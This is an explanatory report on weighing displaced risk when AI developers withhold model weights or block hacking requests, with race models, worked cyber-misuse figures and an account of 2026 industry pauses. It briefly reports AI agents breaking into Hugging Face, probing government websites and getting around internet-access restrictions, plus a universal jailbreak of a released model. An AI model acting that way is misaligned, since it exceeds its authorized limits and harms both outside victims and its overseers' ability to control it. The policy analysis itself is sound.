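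People who warn that restraint will move users to less careful developers assume that the developer holding back is more careful than its rivals. Comparisons of safety practices give this some support. Özcan and colleagues report that an assessment by their organization, the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, found large differences between companies in 2024, with some having robust procedures and others having no structured safety framework. They write that without a common standard, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

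*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation practices for the particular risks of open weights and checked 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026 against them. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

This is good evidence that many destinations get little relevant testing before release. It is weaker evidence about r, because the review does not score closed developers on the same scale, and a poorly tested model may still be harmless. Many of the model families that met no standard may be small or weak.

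Individual developers also differ from the average. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is short compared with a lag of several months, and users can remove some controls once they have the weights. But Z.ai did act on the hazard, so an assessor should not assume that every open-weight developer is careless.

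Closed developers have weaknesses too. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in April 2026 with safeguards meant to reserve its most dangerous cyber skills for vetted users. AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round the safeguards for any request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that outside testers had confirmed this, but AISI could not properly check the final version. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe. In the same article, Transformer mentioned a leak involving Mythos Preview that week and argued that Anthropic's security did not seem good enough for such a dangerous model.

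Such a failure could reverse the comparison between the hosted service and the older open-weight model. Suppose a jailbreak spreads among criminals and the hosted model starts fulfilling all 1,000 requests. If monitoring still stops half of them, the service now produces 100 break-ins instead of 10. The older open-weight model still produces 50, so r falls from 5 to 0.5. Blocking hacking questions entirely would then move criminals to the less dangerous model.

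The value of r then also depends on how quickly the host corrects a mistake. If the host closes the gap after one month, it averages 17.5 break-ins per 1,000 requests over the twelve months, and r for that period is about 2.9. If the host never notices the gap, r stays at 0.5. A developer that claims its rivals are more dangerous should therefore show how quickly it finds and repairs its own failures.

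The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved a different kind of failure. No criminal had asked OpenAI's agents to attack, so safeguards against malicious customers would not have helped.

The danger from such tests does not change r if the developer would run them whether or not it released the model. Not training the model would avoid that danger. If a rival then trained a similar model to fill the gap, the assessor would have to compare how safely the two companies run their tests.

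The incident shows that a leading closed developer could lose control of its own agents, but it does not show that other developers control theirs better. The incident became public because the target detected the attack and published an account. A developer whose tests harm nobody outside the company, or whose victims never find out, has a cleaner record whether or not it is more careful. Counting public incidents would therefore favor companies that disclose little.

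Developers also have a commercial interest in how people see their rivals. On August 17, weeks after the break-in, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with leading cyber skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape" and linked to the launch page of GLM-5.3. The news article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites the test of Kimi K3 alongside his warning and suggests that the threat may be smaller than the alarm implies. Brockman may still be right, since GLM-5.3 is newer than Kimi K3. But OpenAI sells access to closed models, so an assessor should rely on independent tests of both developers' models, not on one company's description of its rival.

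### A range for the cyber model

The developer of the cyber model counted break-ins when it estimated d, so it needs r for the damage per break-in. Most of the break-ins that still happen would involve an older open-weight model or a rival's new one. The developer's own model, if published, would have been just as hard to monitor or recall as these models, so those factors roughly cancel out and the difference in damage comes mostly from capability.

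Skilled groups can finish an attack themselves when a weaker model gets stuck, so the developer might set r for these groups between 0.9 and 1. Casual offenders are more likely to stop where the model stops. The tests on simulated networks suggest that a weaker model may get into a network without reaching the most valuable parts, so r for casual offenders might be between 0.6 and 0.9. Both ranges are invented, like the earlier ones for d, because no public test measures damage per break-in. If a rival publishes an equally capable model early in the year, both ranges should move toward 1.

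## Judging how rival developers respond to restraint

The estimates for the cyber model have so far assumed that the rival will publish an equally capable model after three months, or perhaps nine, whatever the developer does. But keeping the weights private could change the rival's schedule and how carefully it works. Customers who move to a rival bring revenue that helps pay for its next model. A rival can also respond without gaining any customers, simply because it sees that the leader has slowed down.

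In the earlier example, if the developer doesn't publish, attackers carry out 48 break-ins a month until the rival publishes and 50 a month afterwards. If the developer publishes, they carry out 50 a month from the start. Holding back therefore prevents two break-ins for each month before the rival publishes.

| Rival's response if the weights stay private | Break-ins in 12 months | Compared with publishing (600) |
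|---|---|---|
| Keeps to its plan and publishes after three months | 594 | 6 fewer |
| Slows down and publishes after nine months | 582 | 18 fewer |
| Hurries and publishes after one month | 598 | 2 fewer |
| Hurries, skips safety work and raises break-ins to 53 a month | 631 | 31 more |

A change in the rival's publication date alone makes restraint more or less useful, but not harmful. Restraint becomes harmful if rushing also makes the rival's model more dangerous. If the rival publishes after one month, as few as 50.2 break-ins a month would cancel the benefit of restraint. At 53 a month, the displacement fraction is about 1.16, well above the range the developer had assumed.

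### When a rival speeds up and when it slows down

Whether a rival rushes depends on what it gains by rushing, and the leader's pace can raise or lower that gain. The payoffs below are invented. In each case the rival can work carefully or rush, and rushing subtracts 20 points for added spending and accidents. Bold marks the rival's better choice.

| Rival | Its choice | Leader at full speed | Leader slows |
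|---|---|---|---|
| Chasing a single prize | Careful | **10** | 30 |
| | Rush | 0 | **50** |
| Defending its market share | Careful | 10 | **50** |
| | Rush | **30** | 40 |

The rival chasing a single prize is well behind. First place is worth 100 points and second place nothing. While the leader runs at full speed, rushing raises the rival's chance of winning from 10 to 20 percent, too little to make rushing worthwhile. Once the leader slows, rushing raises it from 30 to 70 percent, so the rival speeds up.

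The rival defending its market share is close behind the leader and worries about losing customers. If the leader runs at full speed, the rival keeps customers worth only 10 points by being careful, or 50 by rushing. Even after deducting 20 points for rushing, it does better by rushing, with 30 points. If the leader slows down, the rival keeps 50 points' worth of customers by being careful. Rushing would add only 10 points, less than the 20-point deduction, so the rival slows down too.

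Economists call the two companies' speeds strategic substitutes if one rises when the other falls, and strategic complements if they rise and fall together. Substitutes are more likely when the winner takes nearly everything and the leader's pause gives its rival a realistic chance of winning. Complements are more likely when companies can share a market and hurry mainly because they fear falling behind. Both patterns require rushing to have a downside, because otherwise the rival would rush whatever the leader did.

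### Spending a lead and losing it

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, analyzed a race in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system then causes a disaster with probability 1 minus the team's chosen safety level. If there is no disaster, the outcome is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad for a team as a disaster.

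If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader can choose a safety level of Δ/e without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up and e is the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, for an expected payoff of about 0.3. Letting the leader win also gives the runner-up 0.3 (0.6 times 0.5), so it gains nothing by lowering its own safety.

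A leader can therefore use its lead to be safer, but it becomes less safe if the lead shrinks. If it stops improving its model and the lead falls to 0.1, it can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 40 to 80 percent.

Leaving the race can have the opposite effect. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and µ measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. If µ and e are both 1, five teams choose 0.2 and four teams choose 0.25, so one team's departure cuts the chance of disaster from 80 to 75 percent. Each remaining team becomes more careful because it is more likely to win, and so more likely to suffer from its own shortcuts. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita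 and colleagues with a similar result, in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources toward speed.

The main weakness of Armstrong and colleagues' model is that each team chooses its safety level only once, so no team can watch a leader pause and then react. A developer can use the model to think about how much its lead is worth, but not to predict what a rival will do next month.

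*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models two hostile states that react to each other over many rounds. In each round, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of a technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version offers a better chance of winning but carries a greater risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. Waiting is useful because each state may learn more in every round, and a state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely.

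The effect of a laggard catching up depends on how hostile and how capable it is. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or too weak to have much chance of winning, waits to deploy. If it catches up, it starts deploying, which raises the chance of disaster. A hostile and fairly capable laggard risks using immature technology because it has little chance of winning otherwise, and the leader may then rush to finish first. If this laggard catches up, it becomes more careful because it can get the same performance at less risk.

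A leader that lets a rival close the gap could make the race more or less dangerous. Stafford and colleagues warn against concluding that anyone should help laggards catch up, because reducing hostility may work better.

They also found that safety research can backfire. In one of their examples, enmity is fairly low, and neither state deploys its most powerful version if doing so carries more than about a 20 percent chance of disaster. If research cuts that chance to just under 17 percent, both states deploy it, and the overall chance of disaster goes up. Only larger improvements bring it back down. A developer that paused to work on safety and then shared the results could tempt a rival in the same way. At high enmity, though, rivals may already be taking the risk, and safer technology would then help.

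The model covers the decision to deploy but not the decision to stop research, because both states in it learn at the same average rate whatever they do. When several outcomes are stable, Stafford and colleagues report the least dangerous one, which real rivals may not reach.

### What happens while one side pauses

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause by one country while another, six months behind, keeps going. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, which supply 81 percent of its initial progress in the main scenario. When the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six, even though it is still trying to go as fast as it can.

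How much good the pause does depends on how the leader uses it.

| Leader's policy while the follower races | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the other's danger | Chance if both run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Races too | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and only serves customers | 71% | 96% |
| Slows down whenever its own monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

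The risk ceiling is the clearest example of displaced risk. Without a follower, it would cut the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. But it slows the leader most near the end, when models are most dangerous, giving the follower time to catch up. The follower's contribution to the total risk rises from 13 percentage points to 47. A leader that looked only at its own models would count the ceiling as an improvement.

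These percentages illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The result for a pause with safety research depends heavily on assuming that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other, perhaps by intervening. Without that assumption, the pause cuts the chance of catastrophe by only five percentage points.

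The biggest limitation for an assessor is that Gan assumes the follower races throughout, whatever the leader does. A separate part of the paper does let countries choose. If the other country pauses, Gan gives a country a payoff of 3.2 for advancing secretly and 2.5 for pausing too. If the other advances, the payoffs are 1.0 for advancing and 0.6 for pausing. Each country therefore does better by advancing whatever the other does, so restraint by one side doesn't change the other's best choice unless the two agree to monitor each other.

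In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose their speed of development at every moment, while safety research advances at a steady pace. Whenever the more capable firm's model is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

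Suppose safety advances at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. A firm that slows to that pace while its rival races gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth. If both firms slow, each gives up less, (1 − g)(α − β), because its rival is no longer pulling ahead.

If the danger, measured as an average disaster rate, is below the cost of slowing together, the firms can't sustain a slowdown. If it is above the cost of slowing alone, racing at all times is no longer stable. If it is between the two costs, the firms may either race or slow down together, depending on what each expects of the other.

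In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with costs of 0.5 and 1 and a danger of 0.9, two evenly matched firms that slow down together each earn about 16 percent more than if they race. But if a firm with a small lead slows while its rival keeps racing, then resumes racing once the rival catches up, it earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. Even when the firms end up slowing down together, the one behind first races until it catches up. So a developer that saw its rival speed up during the first few months of a pause could not tell whether the rival planned to stop racing once it caught up.

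This model fits disasters that would ruin the rival too. It fits less well when the harm falls on people outside the firms, because its firms count only their own lost profits. It also assumes that safety research advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, so in the model a firm can't use a pause to speed it up.

Experimental evidence is limited but fits both patterns. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices partly on their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. A developer's caution might therefore encourage caution in a rival, but less so if the rival is behind. The participants were playing a simplified game, without investors or employees, so the size of these effects may be different for companies.

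### Which response the cyber developer should expect

Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model slow down because they share a danger, and that danger is mostly missing for the cyber model. Break-ins at hospitals and water utilities might hurt the rival through scandal or new regulation, but they would not put it out of business, so the developer should not expect the rival to slow down out of fear.

The rival may also have a reason to hurry. If the developer keeps its weights private, the rival can attract attention by publishing the best hacking model that anyone can download. Once another company has published an equally good model, the rival has much less to gain from hurrying.

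Keeping the weights private also gives the rival less to copy. The rival could build directly on published weights, but with hosted access it can study only the model's answers. In Gan's scenario, halving the rate at which the follower picks up the leader's methods increases its catch-up time from 12 months to almost 15. Having less to copy would delay the rival even if it wanted to hurry.

None of the models shows which effect is larger. The developer could keep three months as its central estimate and check whether its decision would change at one month or nine months. It should also ask what the rival would leave out to save time. A rival trying to be first might not accept a delay like the two weeks Z.ai took to strengthen GLM-5.3's controls.

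### The pauses of 2026

Several leading developers slowed parts of their work in the second half of 2026. On August 18, about a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was also on hold, until August 28 according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

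Anthropic described similar steps on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practice tasks. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood in August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. But he noted that the companies had no formal agreement.

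Developers kept releasing models during these weeks. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on August 12 and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, according to 9to5Mac (2026). AFP (2026) reported that OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on September 3, only 16 days after announcing its pause.

On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. According to the news agency ANI (2026), he proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the essay and pledged to match that commitment.

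Altman's pledge is the clearest example from these months of one developer's restraint drawing a similar promise from another. The promise concerned oversight and did not commit either company to a slower pace, but it could affect the pace indirectly. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms have more trouble sustaining a slowdown when they can hide their latest models from each other, because a firm can build a lasting lead before its rival notices. Evaluators who report on unreleased models would help rivals notice sooner.

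Other leaders were divided. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger and hurt smaller firms* (2026) lists Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among those who supported slowing down, though they did not share a plan. According to ETV Bharat (2026), Mark Zuckerberg implied on September 15 that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns.

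OpenAI paused again later that month. By September 25 it had announced that it would halt the remaining training of its most capable models and stop testing and running them with tools. The Press Trust of India (2026) traced the decision to September 20, when an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press (2026) linked it to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. On September 28 Reuters (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

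Competitors kept launching models around the time of this second pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, ten days after Amodei's essay, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, with access restricted at first.

The most recent pause is Anthropic's. The company had dropped an earlier pledge to pause in February, but on November 30 Amodei announced that it would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and compliance work. Smaller research projects continued. A few hours after the announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different measure, flexible limits on how far AI systems should surpass human intelligence.

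### What release dates and statements can reveal

Nobody outside the rival companies knows what they would have done without another developer's restraint, so their actions aren't safe evidence of how they responded to it. Someone could cite the launches of Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to argue that rivals speed up, or Meta's delay and Altman's pledge to argue that they slow down.

The timing rules out some claims about how rivals responded. Grok 4.6 came out six days before OpenAI announced its first pause, so the announcement can't have prompted the release. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days after the report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, far too soon to have trained a model in response. At most, Google could have moved the date of an announcement it was already preparing. A rival that responded to OpenAI's pause by starting a larger training run or shortening its safety tests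 might not release the resulting model for months.

The companies were also reacting to the same events. The break-in at Hugging Face gave every developer with similar agents a reason to check its own controls. If two companies pause in the same month, one may be following the other, or the same incident may have alarmed both. According to WKAR, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September, alleging a third explanation, an illegal deal to slow development.

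Developers' public statements reflect their commercial interests as well as their intentions. David Bellamy, of the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, told NPR that an industry-wide freeze would give the market to whoever has the strongest model today. He estimated that his institute's model is about six months behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A developer in that position has good reason to oppose a freeze that includes it, but it might benefit if only the leaders stopped. Its objection to a freeze therefore doesn't show how it would respond if one competitor paused.

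Better evidence would come from a rival's internal plans. An assessor would compare the dates, computing budget and safety tests the rival had planned before it learned of a pause with what it actually did. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could collect this information if their terms allowed it.

Anthropic's delay offers a better test than the earlier pauses, because Amodei says no safety incident caused it and the company announced in advance how long it should last. If a competitor's plans from early November show a training run starting in March but it starts in January, that would be some evidence that the competitor sped up in response, though not conclusive evidence, since new chips might have arrived early.

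## Adding up the net change in risk

Suppose a developer's model answers 1,000 requests a year for help with hacking, and each answer causes an average of $1,000 of damage. Blocking these requests prevents the $1 million of damage a year that the developer's own model would have caused. But 300 of the requests move to another model, where each causes $2,000 of damage, or $600,000 in total, so the block prevents a net $400,000 of damage a year.

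The $1 million is the headline reduction, the fall in harm at the restrained developer. The $400,000 is the net reduction, which also counts harm elsewhere.

### The formula

Let A be the amount of activity that stops at the restrained developer and h the expected harm from each unit of it. The headline reduction is A × h. Of the activity that stops, d × A continues at a destination, where each unit does r × h of harm. The displaced harm is therefore A × h × d × r, and subtracting it from the headline gives the net reduction:

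net reduction = A × h × (1 − d × r) − R − L

R is any further harm from rivals' responses, such as a rival skipping safety tests to publish first. L is the harm from lost defensive uses, such as a security flaw that stays unfixed because the researcher who would have found it had no suitable model. If the result is negative, the restraint has increased total risk.

All the terms need the same units. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates the expected harm from a type of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm from each success. AI can raise any of these. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates three effects: more attacks, a higher success rate, and access to more valuable or better defended targets. As before, which effects belong in d and which in r depends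 on whether A counts attempts or successful break-ins.

Climate economists use a similar calculation. *Mitigating Emissions Leakage in Incomplete Carbon Markets* (Fowlie and Reguant, 2020) shows that leakage through trade depends on how much foreign production rises and how much carbon each unit emits. If a tax cuts steel production at home by 10 tonnes, and foreign mills make 5 tonnes more with twice the emissions per tonne, the extra foreign emissions cancel the entire cut at home. In the formula's terms, d is 0.5 and r is 2.

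Fowlie and Reguant's median estimate of leakage from a hypothetical American carbon tax on manufacturing is 46 percent. *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (2020) estimates about 70 percent for a Danish carbon tax, so global emissions would fall by only about 30 percent of the Danish reduction. Most economic models give lower rates, between 10 and 30 percent, but Fowlie and Reguant cite one that gives more than 100 percent. Economists get this wide range of answers even with production and trade statistics, and an AI developer has much less data.

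### Where restraint breaks even

Leaving aside R and L, restraint breaks even when d × r equals 1, because the displaced activity then does as much harm as the restraint prevented. *Overlapping Climate Policies* (2021) describes an equivalent case in electricity, where a Dutch policy increases imports and the extra emissions abroad cancel the whole benefit.

These invented cases show how d and r combine:

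| Illustrative case | d | r | Net reduction as a share of the headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some activity moves to a more dangerous model | 0.3 | 2 | 40% |
| The same amount moves to a much more dangerous model | 0.3 | 4 | −20% |
| Most activity moves to a weaker model | 0.9 | 0.5 | 55% |
| Nothing moves for four months, then everything does | 0.67 | 1.5 | 0% |

When d is 0.3, restraint does more harm than good only if the destination is more than 3.3 times as dangerous. That threshold falls to 1.1 when d is 0.9. A developer that expects most of its users to find a substitute therefore needs a much better estimate of r than one that expects most of them to give up.

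The last case is a delay. If no substitute exists for the first four months of a year and everyone switches to one for the remaining eight, d starts at zero and averages two thirds over the year. Restraint then leaves total harm unchanged if the substitute is 1.5 times as dangerous, and prevents 20 percent of the headline harm if it is 1.2 times as dangerous.

Averaging d is safe here because r stays the same. Suppose that for six months the only substitute is a weak model, with d at 0.4 and r at 0.5, and for the next six months a strong model with no safeguards is available, with d at 1 and r at 1.5. Multiplying the average d of 0.7 by the average r of 1 would leave 30 percent of the headline reduction. But d × r is 0.2 in the first period and 1.5 in the second, an average of 0.85, so only 15 percent remains. An assessor should multiply d by r for each period and each group of users before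 adding up the results.

### The cyber model, from low to high

The developer of the cyber model estimated that attackers would use its published weights in 200 break-ins over twelve months. The developer can now apply the formula to its ranges for skilled groups and casual offenders. The unit of harm is the damage from an average break-in with the new weights. We can assume this damage is the same for both groups.

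The ranges already account for when the rival publishes an equally capable model. It does not publish one during the year at the low end of d, publishes one after three months at the high end, and after seven and a half months at the midpoint.

The developer also needs to estimate the defense lost by withholding the weights, which the earlier totals left out. Suppose security researchers with confidential code would have used the published weights to prevent 20 break-ins a year. Without the weights, half of this work continues with an older model that is 80 percent as effective, so it prevents eight break-ins a year. The loss is 12 a year, or one a month, until the rival publishes its weights and the researchers can use those instead.

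| Illustrative numbers, in break-ins | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival publishes | Not this year | After 7.5 months | After 3 months |
| Skilled groups (160): d and r | 0.95 and 0.9 | 0.975 and 0.95 | 1 and 1 |
| Casual offenders (40): d and r | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.725 and 0.75 | 0.85 and 0.9 |
| Harm prevented, skilled groups | 23.2 | 11.8 | 0 |
| Harm prevented, casual offenders | 25.6 | 18.3 | 9.4 |
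| Lost defense | −12 | −7.5 | −3 |
| **Net reduction** | **36.8** | **22.6** | **6.4** |
| Share of the headline (200) | 18% | 11% | 3% |

Keeping the weights private reduces risk in all three cases, but by much less than the headline reduction. The developer's central forecast was that the rival would publish after three months, so the developer should rely most on the high column, where only 3 percent of the headline reduction remains.

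### Which input decides the answer

The rival's publication date has the largest effect on the size of the benefit because it changes d, r and the lost defense together. The most important separate estimate is r for skilled groups, who would commit four fifths of the break-ins. Raising it from 0.9 to 1, with everything else at its middle value, cuts the net reduction from about 30 to 15. Varying any one of the other three values of d and r across its range keeps the net reduction between about 18 and 27.

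None of these four estimates exceeds 1, so none can make the restraint harmful by itself, but lost defensive work could. Before the rival publishes, restraint prevents the equivalent of three or four break-ins a month. Losing defensive work that would have prevented as many would cancel that benefit. We assumed a loss equivalent to one break-in a month, but no published study appears to have measured this loss for a withheld model. The developer could learn more by asking security researchers what they would do with the weights than by running another capability test.

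The rival's response could also reverse the result. In the earlier case where the rival hurries, skips safety work and publishes after one month, break-ins rise to 53 a month instead of 50. Three extra break-ins a month over the remaining eleven months make R equal to 33. Because the rival publishes sooner, the benefit is also smaller than the 9.4 break-ins calculated for publication after three months. Total harm would rise by the equivalent of at least 24 break-ins.

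The low and high columns set every estimate of d and r at the same end of its range. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) instead uses a simulation that draws a random value for each input, calculates the result and repeats this many times. If we drew d and r independently and evenly from their ranges, the harm prevented, before lost defense, would fall between 20 and 40 in roughly nine in ten results, compared with the table's range of 9 to 49.

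The narrower range would mislead, though, because the estimates are not independent. An early publication by the rival would raise them all at once. The National Research Council describes the same mistake in chemical safety models, which often treat failures as independent even though one earthquake could break a pipe, the barrier around it and the equipment meant to contain the leak. The simulation should draw a publication date first, then choose d and r to match that date.

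### How much the headline matters

The share of the headline that remains does not depend on the average cost of a break-in, which is useful because estimates of the damage from cybercrime vary so much. Anterola and colleagues use a figure of about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They treat the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound.

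The cost of a break-in does matter if the assessor estimates R or L separately in dollars. If restraint prevents 30 break-ins in the middle case, before subtracting $45 million for lost defense, it is worthwhile when a break-in costs $2 million but not when it costs $1 million.

Some errors cancel out when the developer compares two options. If it overlooks 100 break-ins that would happen whether or not it publishes, both totals are too low but the difference between them is right. The National Research Council makes this argument for comparing two similar plant designs, and advises much more skepticism about estimates of a single plant's failure rate. It also warns that errors cancel only if they affect both options equally. If the developer overlooks the possible theft of private weights, its risk estimate for hosted access will be too low, but its estimate for publication won't change.

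### What a single number hides

A net reduction of 22.6 break-ins doesn't show who benefits. In the middle case, most of the benefit goes to organizations that casual offenders would have attacked, while customers of the security researchers are worse off. If those customers are mostly small hospitals, total break-ins could fall even though hospitals face more attacks.

A count of break-ins leaves out the benefits that other people lose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that open weights let people with few resources study a model, adapt it to uses such as a minority language or medical notes, and keep sensitive data on their own devices. An assessor could estimate the value of these uses, but adding that value to the formula would mean deciding how many lost translations are as bad as one break-in.

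An average also hides the worst single event. Suppose an average break-in costs $2 million, and publishing the weights creates a 1 percent chance of a $5 billion attack that no older model could carry out. That chance adds $50 million to the expected loss, as much as 25 average break-ins. Counting it would more than double the net reduction in the middle case, even though the attack is unlikely. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding a disaster would give that chance much more weight than 25 ordinary break-ins.

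Laws may also treat a single large event differently. According to Anterola and colleagues, California and New York require companies to mitigate risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. California counts the damage from a single incident, so a company can't tell from an annual average whether it is near the threshold.

r may be very different for the worst event. In the tests on the Chrome browser, the open-weight model Kimi K3 got partway through many attacks but never achieved the most serious outcome. An attacker using such a model might do nearly as much damage as before in an ordinary break-in but have almost no chance of causing a disaster. A developer should therefore calculate the net change in the chance of a disaster separately.

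The National Research Council found a similar split around chemical plants. Community groups often focus on the worst accident and take little interest in its estimated probability, while plant staff point to the low probability as a reason not to spend more on safety. The community groups have some reason to doubt these estimates, which often leave out human error and failures with a common cause and so make accidents seem less likely than they are.

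Finally, an average treats a reversible mistake the same as a permanent one. A developer that keeps its model weights private can still publish them later, but publishing them is permanent. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls this the irreversibility dilemma.

This can make waiting better even when publishing has a positive expected value. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that publishing would do 10 units of good and a 10 percent chance that it would do 50 units of harm. Publishing now would do 4 units of good on average. Suppose also that the developer could find out which case is true by waiting six months, but the delay would halve the good. It would then have a 90 percent chance of doing 5 units of good and would otherwise not publish, for an average of 4.5. Waiting is slightly better, but only because the developer learns which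 case is true.

Restraint can have permanent effects as well. If it prompts a rival to publish, nobody can recall the rival's weights either.

### Ranking the options hazard by hazard

Chemical engineers could not agree on how to weigh different hazards in a single score, and the National Research Council notes that the weights in proposed indexes often lack a clear justification. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's alternative to a single score is to rank the options separately for each hazard.

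A project for the Department of Homeland Security tried to show the hazards at each step of the whole supply chain, partly to reveal risk transfer. Anstey, Foltz and colleagues (2012), in *Inherently Safer Technology Gaps Analysis Study*, supplied data for it from Sandia National Laboratories. The project's charts gave each process separate scores for steps such as making, storing and transporting its ingredients, instead of one total.

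The choice of acid in oil refining shows why the steps matter. Refineries can use either hydrofluoric or sulfuric acid to make a component of gasoline. Anstey and colleagues estimated that the two processes hold roughly the same amount of acid on site. But a refinery making 10,000 barrels a day needs only one or two truckloads of fresh hydrofluoric acid a month, while one making 15,000 barrels a day uses five to seven tanker loads of sulfuric acid every day. Adjusted for refinery size, the sulfuric acid process needs about 50 to 140 times as many loads. Some refineries avoid road transport by recycling the sulfuric acid on site or sending it through a pipeline. To combine the risks into a single score, someone would have to decide how many loads of sulfuric acid are as bad as one of hydrofluoric acid.

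Sandia's work stopped in January 2012 for lack of money. It considered only people breathing in toxic chemicals, not long-term illness or environmental damage, so even these charts left out some hazards.

The developer of the cyber model could rank its options in a similar way. Here 1 is best, and the rankings are illustrative:

| | Publish the weights | Hosted access | Delete the model |
|---|---|---|---|
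| Ordinary break-ins | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Worst single attack | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Lost defensive work | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Access for people with few resources | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to change course later | 3 | 1 | 2 |

No option is best in every row. Deleting the model prevents more direct misuse than any other option, but it also denies the model to every defender, and the developer would have to retrain it to reverse the decision. Hosted access ranks second for the worst attack because someone could steal the weights.

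The rankings do not show how large the differences are, so the developer should put its estimates beside them. It should not add up the ranks, because that would give every row the same weight. If it chooses hosted access, it can say openly that it accepts losing some defensive work in return for fewer break-ins.

### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to leave out d and report the headline reduction as the benefit. An assessor who did this for the cyber model would claim to prevent 200 break-ins when the true number is between 6 and 24. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare open-weight models with the tools people already have. Without that comparison, an assessor cannot tell how much of the harm would happen anyway.

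Safety frameworks can encourage this mistake. Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds that trigger extra safeguards at leading developers. OpenAI's two thresholds describe what a model can do without giving a comparison case. Google DeepMind's threshold uses a world without generative AI as the comparison, but attackers already have generative AI. Such thresholds can help a developer decide when to investigate, but crossing one doesn't show how much harm restraint would prevent.

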